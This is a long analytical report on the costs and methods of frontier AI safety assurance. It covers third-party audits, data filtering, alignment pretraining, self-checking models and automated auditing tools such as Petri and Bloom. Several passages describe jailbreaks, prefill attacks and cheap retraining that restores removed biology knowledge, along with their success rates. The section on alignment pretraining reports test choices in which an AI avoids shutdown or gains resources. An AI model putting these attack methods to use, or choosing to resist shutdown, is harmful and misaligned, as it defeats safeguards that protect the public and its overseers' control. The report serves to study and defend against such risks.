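More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed a stricter set of terms, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want each company to admit several evaluation organisations, and each evaluator to control what it writes and disclose its methods and access. No evaluator should be owned by an AI company, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on its findings, though it could charge a fixed fee. The ban on other business might exclude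 large accounting and consulting firms, which have the most auditing experience but may also sell services to the developers.

### What compliance might cost

Official estimates exist for much smaller systems. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. It assumed an average system worth about €170,000, so the total was between 5% and 9% of the system's value. Those percentages are not useful for estimating costs for frontier models, because the work of writing a safety framework or checking a company's controls does not grow in proportion to the training budget.

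An independent estimate of the cost of complying with a frontier AI law is much lower. In 2025, the policy analyst Will Rinehart asked language models how many hours a company would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $107,000 to $281,000 in the first year and $28,000 to $160,000 a year afterwards. These figures rest on the models' guesses rather than company records. They also exclude the fee for an outside audit, which the early version required but the final version does not.

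No government appears to have published an estimate of the cost of a frontier audit. The closest figures come from METR. Its six people at Anthropic would cost about $3 million a year in salaries at the rate assumed earlier, and it reportedly wanted more than $10 million for a rigorous two-month investigation. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, those sums would be 0.6% and 2% of annual revenue. For Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $3 million is less than 0.005%. An Illinois audit could be much cheaper, because the auditor only has to check compliance with the law, not reconstruct an incident from millions of tokens of transcripts.

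Illinois's penalties may be too small to make a reluctant developer pay for a thorough audit. According to Levi and colleagues, a large developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit costs $3 million, paying the first penalty could be cheaper. A developer might still comply to protect its reputation, or choose a cheaper, less thorough audit.

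### New York City's audits of hiring software

Most of these regimes are too new to have results. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is old enough to show how an audit mandate can fail. Employers that use certain software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the software.

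The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software. There is no official record of audit prices because nobody has to disclose them. The price of such a narrow test would also be a poor guide to the price of a frontier audit.

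In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates for 13. The true compliance rate could be much higher, because the law covers only software that largely determines a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published report broke the law or was never subject to it. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results decided the law did not apply to them.

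New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two, and rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about software that nobody has disclosed.

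Illinois avoids some of these problems. Its computing and revenue thresholds leave a developer less room to decide that it is exempt, and only a handful of companies meet them, so the attorney general will notice a missing report. But Illinois has no pass mark either. An auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, and a developer could comply fully while selling a model that an expert can jailbreak in ten minutes.

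### How much an audit should cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its security and the models it uses only internally. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

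Level 1 is the best practice of early 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They recommend level 2, which requires more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's work at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty, since the company chose which transcripts the investigators saw.

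Their other recommendations mostly concern auditors' independence and how quickly findings go out of date. Auditors would disclose financial ties, wait before taking jobs at companies they had audited, and work under standard contracts so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. A body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed, such as after a model update. Automated monitoring would check for such changes between full audits. These measures would make audits more reliable, and probably more expensive than the yearly audit that Illinois requires.

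A developer can do some of this work itself. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team that reports directly to the board, as similar teams do in banks and listed companies. The EU code already requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues rate what a team could examine:

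| Subject of the audit | Cost | How quickly findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour and safeguards | High | Quickly | High |
| Surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring | Medium | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Low | Slowly | Low |
| All three | High | Slowly | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they show which audits a mandate could encourage. A developer that wants only a valid certificate would choose a governance audit, which is cheap, rarely delays a release and stays valid for a long time. That audit is also the least likely to find a jailbreak. Gomez and colleagues consider model audits the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but these are the most expensive and go out of date fastest.

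Choosing how often to audit involves a similar conflict. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. A developer working at that pace would release three models between annual audits, so the published report might describe a model that customers no longer use. Quarterly or continuous audits would keep up better, but engineers would spend more time answering auditors' questions.

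Security and independence also conflict. Auditors who can read a company's code, logs and training records can verify more of its claims, but each additional person with that access increases the risk of theft. Employees are easier to supervise than an outside firm but less free to contradict their managers. Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which an internal chief auditor hires outside specialists and gives each only the access needed for the task. The most sensitive material could stay in a controlled room or be available for a limited time. This seems a good way to run routine checks, but the public would still need an outsider to confirm that the internal team was doing its job.

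### Whether companies act on the findings

An audit improves safety only if somebody repairs what it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies make these repairs. It covered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a named model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

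The researchers found no adequate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%. They counted a response as adequate only if the company had taken a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as adding a safeguard or changing the model, and had publicly attributed it to the finding. They found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

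The 86% is an upper limit on the share of findings that companies ignored, because developers often repair faults without announcing them. They may have good reason not to describe a weakness that attackers could still exploit, or they may fix several faults at once and credit nobody. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the unrepaired share would be 43%. The count also depends on the researchers' judgement of which responses were proportionate, and it does not measure whether the announced repairs worked.

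Even so, the result is a good reason to require a public response. In the cost formula, an audit mandate makes a developer pay for finding faults but leaves repair and re-testing optional. Illinois requires the auditor to recommend improvements, but Levi and colleagues mention no duty to adopt them. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those regulators have for food, drugs and transport. A developer could keep the details of a weakness confidential and still tell the regulator when it fixed the fault and who re-tested it.

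### Paperwork, small firms and shared standards

The most serious objection to mandatory audits is that auditors do not yet have reliable tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing benchmarks. Companies also do not make standard, precise claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or reject. A mandate could therefore produce well-documented audits that establish very little, and take resources away from research into better tests. Brundage and colleagues support audits but also warn that they could become a "checkbox exercise".

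The objection is weaker for questions auditors can already answer, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its classifiers covered all the traffic it claimed, and whether someone with the authority to stop a release saw the results. An auditor with access to Anthropic's logs might have noticed sooner that its bioweapon classifiers were not checking contractors' traffic. For jailbreaks, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards already offers a concrete test that a model can fail.

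Critics also fear that mandates will burden small firms. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue from a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, but 10% from a firm with revenue of $10 million. The three state laws avoid this by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties, and the Reason Foundation praises California's law for staying narrow. But exempt developers could still build dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024 partly because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A bill in Michigan would cover some cheaper models, but only from developers whose models cost more than $100 million in computing over a year.

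For large developers, satisfying several regimes separately may be a bigger problem than the price of any one audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit costs $1 million and that 60% of that pays for learning how the company works and collecting evidence. Three separate audits would cost $3 million. If all three regimes accepted the same evidence, the total would be $0.6 million + 3 × $0.4 million = $1.8 million, a saving of 40%. Shared standards would also let readers compare different companies' results.

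American states have made audits easier by copying each other's AI safety laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois follow the same basic template. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when expectations are defined, and called California's new laws a small step towards that. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement.

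A common standard could also lock in weak tests, and every auditor would then miss the same faults. Legislators could reduce that risk by standardising the parts of an audit that change slowly, such as access, conflicts of interest and report formats, while leaving auditors free to choose their attacks. A developer would then negotiate the terms of access once, and the auditor could spend more of its budget on attacks that the developer had not prepared for.

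## Changing the training data instead of patching afterwards

A developer could remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, or add examples of good conduct, instead of auditing and patching the finished model. Ji and colleagues judged in 2024 that cleaning the data would be effective but not worth the cost. Later experiments suggest that cleaning is cheap, at least for one subject at a time. But the protection has gaps, and the developer still needs most of the usual safeguards.

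### A filter for one subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested removing material from the training data of open-weight models, because developers cannot patch copies that people have downloaded. The researchers, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted a model with ordinary biology knowledge but little that would help someone make a biological weapon. They used published papers on topics such as dual-use virology as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous text.

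Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model read 15,231 of these papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in general text. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of these papers than of biology in general. Any document with at least two of the terms goes on to the second stage, and the other 91.58% of pretraining documents go straight into the training data.
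2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads what the keyword list caught and discards anything that scores above a threshold.

The keyword list caught 98% of the target documents in the researchers' tests, but on a varied sample more than half of what it caught was harmless. The classifier is meant to keep that harmless text in the training data. The researchers compared a strong filter, which discards everything the list catches, with a weaker one that also applies the classifier to the last 50 billion tokens of training. Both removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. In those last 50 billion tokens, the strong filter removed 9.36% and the weaker one 4.96%.

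They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Guessing would score 25% on the weapons-related questions below.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

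When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, so their higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect clues in the options. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test. The researchers removed 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remain. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. But even the unfiltered model was weak by the standards of 2025, and the test measures knowledge of facts, which is only part of what making a weapon requires.

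### How much retraining the filter withstood

O'Brien and colleagues next tested whether someone who downloads the model could restore the missing knowledge. They retrained it on the papers the filter was designed to catch, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. (A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after a batch of text.) For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes a forbidden subject.

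Earlier post-training defences had typically failed within several hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of these defences. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles soon defeated circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about weapons. This difference fits the evidence that post-training mostly hides knowledge. An attacker only has to uncover what circuit breaking hid, but has to teach a filtered model the subject.

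The computing needed to teach a model the missing material is still cheap. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $60 at $1.75 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more. They expect good training text to be the bigger obstacle. The stand-in papers belong to a set of collections and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble a truly dangerous collection. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be. An attacker with the expertise to choose the right papers would also need the model less.

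To strengthen the filter, the researchers had a language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the altered papers into the last part of training. This made the filtered models slightly slower to learn the real facts during an attack, but it often raised their scores on the weapons questions before any attack. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

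### Dangerous information in the prompt

The filter's main weakness is that a model can still use information it is given after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well with the abstract, because the filter had removed facts about one subject without affecting their ability to understand text. A model with a search tool could find such abstracts itself.

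Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, so each method makes up for a weakness in the other. Filtered models with circuit breaking were also the most robust overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and then put the information in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model would add little. That is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where much of a model's help would be in finding dozens of papers, combining them and explaining what went wrong at each step. The researchers also suggest that a company running its own model could benefit from the weakness by keeping sensitive papers in a separate library and connecting the model to it only for trusted users.

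### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Discarding whole documents wastes harmless text, and a document that passes may still contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them.

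Labelling the tokens was the hard part, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford started from about 600 internal features that respond to medical text in one of Google's Gemma models. They used these features to label a sample of documents, then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. This classifier needed little enough compute to run on the whole training set.

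They measured the effect as a slowdown in computing. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computing, the slowdown is 100. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when they discarded documents and more than 7,000 when they replaced tokens. Both figures rose steadily with model size. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

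Rathi and Radford separately tested how much retraining an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge, which the 7,000 figure does not measure. They retrained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until each matched an unfiltered model. Models trained with tokens replaced needed 13 times as much text as models treated with a leading method for making a finished model forget a subject. Models trained with documents discarded needed only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two studies used different subjects, models and rival defences, and because Rathi and Radford counted the text needed for a full recovery, while O'Brien and colleagues tracked test scores over a fixed amount of retraining. Larger models also needed less retraining in proportion to their pretraining, whatever the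 defence, although this proportion fell more slowly with filtering than with the forgetting method.

Token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the removed subject, even though the model knew less about it. After the same refusal training, the model with replaced tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a model can easily tell the kinds of text it has seen from the kinds it hasn't. But the filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train such a model to refuse questions about one removed subject and discuss another.

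The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of them, even a small rise in errors made the filter much weaker. A developer can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but the model then loses some of the abilities it was meant to keep. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse in models much larger than theirs, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

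### When removal makes a model harder to correct

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025), however, argues that a model may need to see toxic text in pretraining for later training to steer it away from toxicity. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that study and another from the same year found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. The proposed explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

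O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies but not to knowledge. Being insulting or attempting a harmful request takes no rare facts, and a model can learn either tendency from many ordinary texts. A laboratory technique is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so removing those documents can leave a gap in the model's knowledge. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, but it accounts for the results on both sides. A developer that accepts it would filter out virology protocols and leave most rude forum posts in.

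Even for knowledge, the line between safe and harmful can be hard to draw. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects in which they controlled every fact a model saw. Stating that a certain drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming the drug to someone who asks how to cause heart failure counts as harmful. They removed all the harmful statements, trained a small model on the rest and taught it to refuse harmful requests.

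The model refused direct requests, but attackers who supplied the first word of its answer succeeded 30.6% of the time. After further training on harmless data, attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time. The model evidently derived the harmful answers by reversing the warnings. When the researchers removed the warnings too, both rates fell almost to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%.

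The model had only 135 million parameters, and real medicine is far more complicated than a table of drugs and effects. Still, the problem seems likely to arise wherever warnings and instructions contain the same facts, as they often do in toxicology and computer security. Filtering should work best on subjects that ordinary users rarely need to know about.

### Adding examples of good conduct

Adding training data may work better than removing it when the goal is to change a model's tendencies. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or attack people, from science fiction to AI safety research. A model trained to predict this text may also predict that an AI assistant, the role it will later play, will behave badly.

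In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models of the same size and design as those in *Deep Ignorance*. They had other language models write millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and makes either the good choice or the bad one. They mixed one kind or the other into the training text, at about 1% of the total. They also trained a model on text with most discussion of AI removed.

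Each test question asked the model to choose between two actions. The bad one would typically help an AI avoid being shut down, gain resources or protect its own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the training documents described similar situations, with about 2,800 good examples per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table gives the share of bad choices, first for questions with matching documents and then for those without.

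| Change to the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45%, 40% | 34%, 31% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31%, 22% | 28%, 23% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9%, 6% | 9%, 7% |
| Good examples added only in the last billion tokens | 1%, 1% | 9%, 9% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51%, 40% | 21%, 15% |

The figures after post-training are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the effect persisted after post-training. It also extended to the unmatched questions, but only their content was unfamiliar. The same language model had written them in the same two-choice format, so they are a much easier test than a long task with real tools.

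The last row of the table is some evidence that bad data can help. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices than the model trained on unaltered data. But when Tice and colleagues added this text only near the end of pretraining, the model still made bad choices on more than 40% of the matched questions after post-training. The effect depends so heavily on timing that a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

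Good post-training might have achieved as much without the extra documents. Tice and colleagues gave the matched questions to OLMo 2, a publicly available model of similar size trained without those documents, and it chose badly only 8% of the time under the same instructions. OLMo 2 differs in too many ways for a fair comparison, but its score suggests that the 34% starting point was easy to improve on. The experiment's post-training mainly targeted misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than the kinds of choice the questions tested.

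The safety tax was small on average but larger on some tests. With good examples throughout training, the average score over seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45%, and the score on a set of elementary science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Adding the examples only at the end lowered the average to 47%. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

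The improvement lasted through further training on 728 million tokens of harmless material. But when the researchers retrained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or dangerous sports recommendations, every version began to misbehave in unrelated conversations too, including the one whose early training had included good examples.

Results from leading developers are mixed. The effect of OpenAI's bad midtraining documents tended to fade when the company trained the model to reason, a stage that Tice and colleagues left out. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* found that teaching reasons worked better than giving examples resembling the test. Tice and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their most effective documents closely resembled the test, while general stories about well-behaved AI characters helped much less. They suggest that their models may have been too small to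 apply the lesson of a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. If so, larger models might benefit from broader and less repetitive examples, but nobody has run the same comparison at both sizes.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues used a small safety classifier to insert a short verdict into the pretraining data after every hundred words or so, on whether the preceding passage was safe. An unsafe verdict also included the type of harm and ended the document. They added similar verdicts to the post-training examples. A model trained this way interrupts its own answers to judge them, and stops if the verdict is unsafe. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and this method addresses that weakness.

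The main experiment used models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Li and colleagues compared their method with standard training and with SafeLM, an earlier model whose developers filtered and rewrote its pretraining data. All three models refused nearly all direct requests. The self-checking model was the hardest to break, both with strings found by computer search and with answers the attacker had begun. After retraining on harmful examples, it gave harmful help in 7% of cases, compared with more than 75% for each of the other two. In the artificial world of drugs, adding verdicts to the filtered data reduced the two attack success rates from 30.6% to 7.6% and from 43.2% to 2.2%, without making the model less accurate.

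The 7% rate applies only when the developer controls the retraining. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own examples into the attacker's data and made every answer begin with the marker that opens a verdict. A company that sells retraining through its own interface could do both. When the researchers did neither, as would be the case with a downloaded model, the rate rose to 79.5% after harmful retraining and 20.75% after harmless retraining. The method therefore offers little protection for open-weight models, where filtering is most useful.

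Li and colleagues also tried teaching the verdicts only in post-training, which would be cheaper. Those models recognised 80% of unsafe answers, against 91% for models that had seen verdicts from the start, and harmful retraining soon removed the behaviour. But the models that started early were slightly more likely to call a safe answer unsafe, which would increase over-refusal. Their advantage in recognising unsafe answers also shrank as model size increased to four billion parameters. The researchers suggest that, for larger models, adding verdicts only in the later part of pretraining might keep much of the benefit.

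The text needs labelling only once. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Running the 600-million-parameter classifier over all the text would therefore add roughly 12% to the computation needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model (2 × 0.6 ÷ (6 × 1.7)), and a much smaller percentage for a large model. The verdicts also make every answer longer. If each verdict takes three to five tokens, and a hundred words take about 130, answers grow by 2% to 4%. This overhead recurs with every answer and is larger than the 1% Anthropic reports for its latest classifiers.

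### Resistance to retraining and to prompts

A hostile prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the attacker is limited to what the model has already learned and what the prompt contains. Retraining changes the parameters and can teach the model something new. A model may withstand one attack and fail against the other, so the results depend on which attack was used in a study.

| Study | Retraining | Hostile prompts |
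|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Held out for about 10,000 steps | Better than circuit breaking against computer-searched strings, worse when the prompt included 16 worked examples; failed when the prompt contained the information |
| Rathi and Radford | Up to 13 times as durable as a forgetting method | Not tested |
| Tice and colleagues | Survived harmless retraining; failed after narrow harmful retraining | Not tested; measured the model's choices in ordinary prompts |
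| Li and colleagues | Worked only while the developer controlled retraining and use | Better than both rival models |

For a company that keeps its model behind an interface, prompts are a more common threat than retraining. Wolf and colleagues' proof does not cover facts a model never learned, so filtering the training data helps against prompts, provided the attacker does not already have those facts. Retraining matters more for open-weight developers, and the only strong results against it come from removing training data.

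### Paying once or paying repeatedly

Filtering costs more as the amount of text grows, whereas the cost of patching depends on the number of faults. O'Brien and colleagues calculated that their full two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computing for one model. About 70% of that went on preparation, such as generating labelled examples, which they would not have to repeat for a larger dataset. Running the filter added only about 0.25%.

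The share should be smaller still for large models, because filtering a document takes the same amount of computing whatever the model's size. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that has 501.3 billion parameters, uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Running the same filter on that much text would add about 0.1% to the computing needed for pretraining.

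These percentages are based on arithmetic operations, and the actual cost can be higher. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter on 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. Training a model took about 15,632 chip-hours, so the filter used 18% as much chip time. That is higher than its share of operations, presumably because the chips were idle or inefficient for much of the filtering run. At $1.75 per chip-hour, the filter cost about $5,000 and the model $27,000. Neither figure includes the time experts would need to define each new subject and check the labels.

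A mistake could be far more expensive than the filter. The expected cost is

F + q × R

where F is the cost of filtering, R is the cost of pretraining the model again and q is the chance that a mistake makes this necessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that pretraining costs $1 billion, filtering five subjects costs $5 million, and each cycle of testing and patching costs $500,000.

| Chance of having to retrain | Expected cost of filtering | Patching cycles it must save |
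|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 million | 10 |
| 1% | $15 million | 30 |
| 5% | $55 million | 110 |

Even a small risk of having to retrain matters more than the price of the filter. A developer that expected to run only five patching cycles, as in the earlier example, would not save money at any of these risk levels by filtering. It would need another reason to filter, such as protection that patches can't provide.

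Most filtering mistakes, however, would not require training a new model. If the filter removes too much, the developer can train the model further on the missing text. Rathi and Radford think this would be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker, and suggest offering the filtered model to the public and the restored one to trusted users. If the filter removes too little, the developer cannot easily remove the knowledge from the model, but it can rely on refusal training and classifiers, as it would have without the filter. It can then correct the filter for the next model, having lost only what it spent on filtering.

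An open-weight developer has less room for error because it can't recall copies of the old model, even if it pretrains a new one. It should therefore remove too much data rather than too little, and test the removal on small models first. At $27,000 each, 20 models like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $550,000, roughly the same as one hypothetical patching cycle. Tests on small models might still miss a problem that appears only at full size.

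Adding good examples carries much less financial risk, because a developer can do it at the end of training. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, so the last billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the total, cost roughly $60. Half of those tokens were newly written examples, which would cost another $500 at an assumed $1 per million tokens. A developer that disliked the result could go back to the saved model and try again, which makes the economics closer to those of a patch than those of a filter.

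For a company with many users, neither method removes the largest safety cost, running overhead, which made up most of the large service's bill in the earlier example. Filtering the training data adds no running overhead, but it saves money only if the company can switch off a safeguard that does. Switching off its weapons classifiers would be a considerable risk, because users can still put dangerous information in a prompt. Filtering is therefore mainly a cheap extra layer of protection for a hosted model, but it may be the most durable protection available for an open-weight model.

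### Developers still rely on post-training

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers already filter their pretraining data to some extent for safety, then add the usual post-training. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a commercial model's safety comes from its data.

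Beam is a recent example of a model that combined careful data selection with the usual safety work after training. Reflection chose the pretraining text for quality and diversity, then used reinforcement learning in post-training to make the model safer. Reflection also tested Beam for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and computer security, ran its own human and automated red-teaming, and had outsiders, including Gray Swan and the security company Irregular, test the model before release.

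Even after this work, Beam refused or redirected only 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's tests, and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection reports that no comparable open-weight model refused or redirected more harmful requests. These rates apply to Beam as released, before anyone retrains it.

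## Automating the search for faults and the repairs

AI models can now do much of the work of finding and repairing faults. They can attack the model being tested, read the transcripts and look for repairs, usually for far less than people would charge. But someone still has to check the results, which limits the savings.

### How an automated audit runs

Petri is a free testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. It uses three models: the target under test, an auditor that plays everyone and everything the target deals with, and a judge that grades the result. As Anthropic describes it, an audit runs as follows:

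1. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to test. In one, the target works for a company whose files contain evidence of wrongdoing.
2. The auditor plans the test, writes the target's standing instructions and invents the user and the tools. If the target opens a file or sends an email, the auditor makes up the result.
3. If an approach fails, the auditor can take the conversation back to an earlier point and try another.
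4. The judge scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, so that researchers can start with the most worrying cases.

A researcher working by hand would have to build the fake company, write its documents and read every transcript. With Petri, testing an idea takes minutes of a person's time.

Petri's first release tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make it independent of any AI developer. Version 3 lets users change the auditor and the target separately.

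Petri searches broadly for unexpected behaviour. Bloom, a companion tool that is now part of Petri, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, in which a model works out what the behaviour would look like, invents scenarios that might provoke it, plays them out with the model being tested, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour. The team tested 16 models for four behaviours, running three sets of 100 conversations for each pair of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all. Designing and generating these tests took only a few days.

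### The price of an audit

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* says that a full audit, with more than 170 seeds and up to 30 turns each, takes "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend". The auditor usually uses the most tokens, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, because it sees the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, a model that rereads everything over T turns reads

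k × T(T + 1)/2

tokens. With 1,000 tokens a turn and 30 turns, that is 465,000 tokens, which cost $1.40 at $3 per million. The target reads about as much. The judge reads the finished 30,000 tokens once, for 15 cents at $5 per million, and writing them costs 45 cents at $15 per million. The total is about $3.40 per seed, or roughly $600 for 181 seeds.

The auditor's private reasoning would add to this estimate, but discounts for rereading text would reduce it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a price for stored text of one-tenth the normal rate. Stopping conversations after 15 turns would also cut the amount of text read by about three-quarters, but it would miss faults that appear only later.

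Human readers would cost far more. A transcript of 30,000 tokens is about 23,000 words, which takes an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 181 of them would take about 280 hours and cost $28,000 at $100 an hour, compared with $27 for the judge. Automated reading can also be expensive. METR's bill at OpenAI was $400,000, but the transcripts in that investigation were much longer and METR kept asking new questions about them.

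### When a cheap judge saves money

To test how accurately a model can act as a judge, Gupta and colleagues graded 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next with 0.75. The sample was small, and the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by correcting these models' mistakes.

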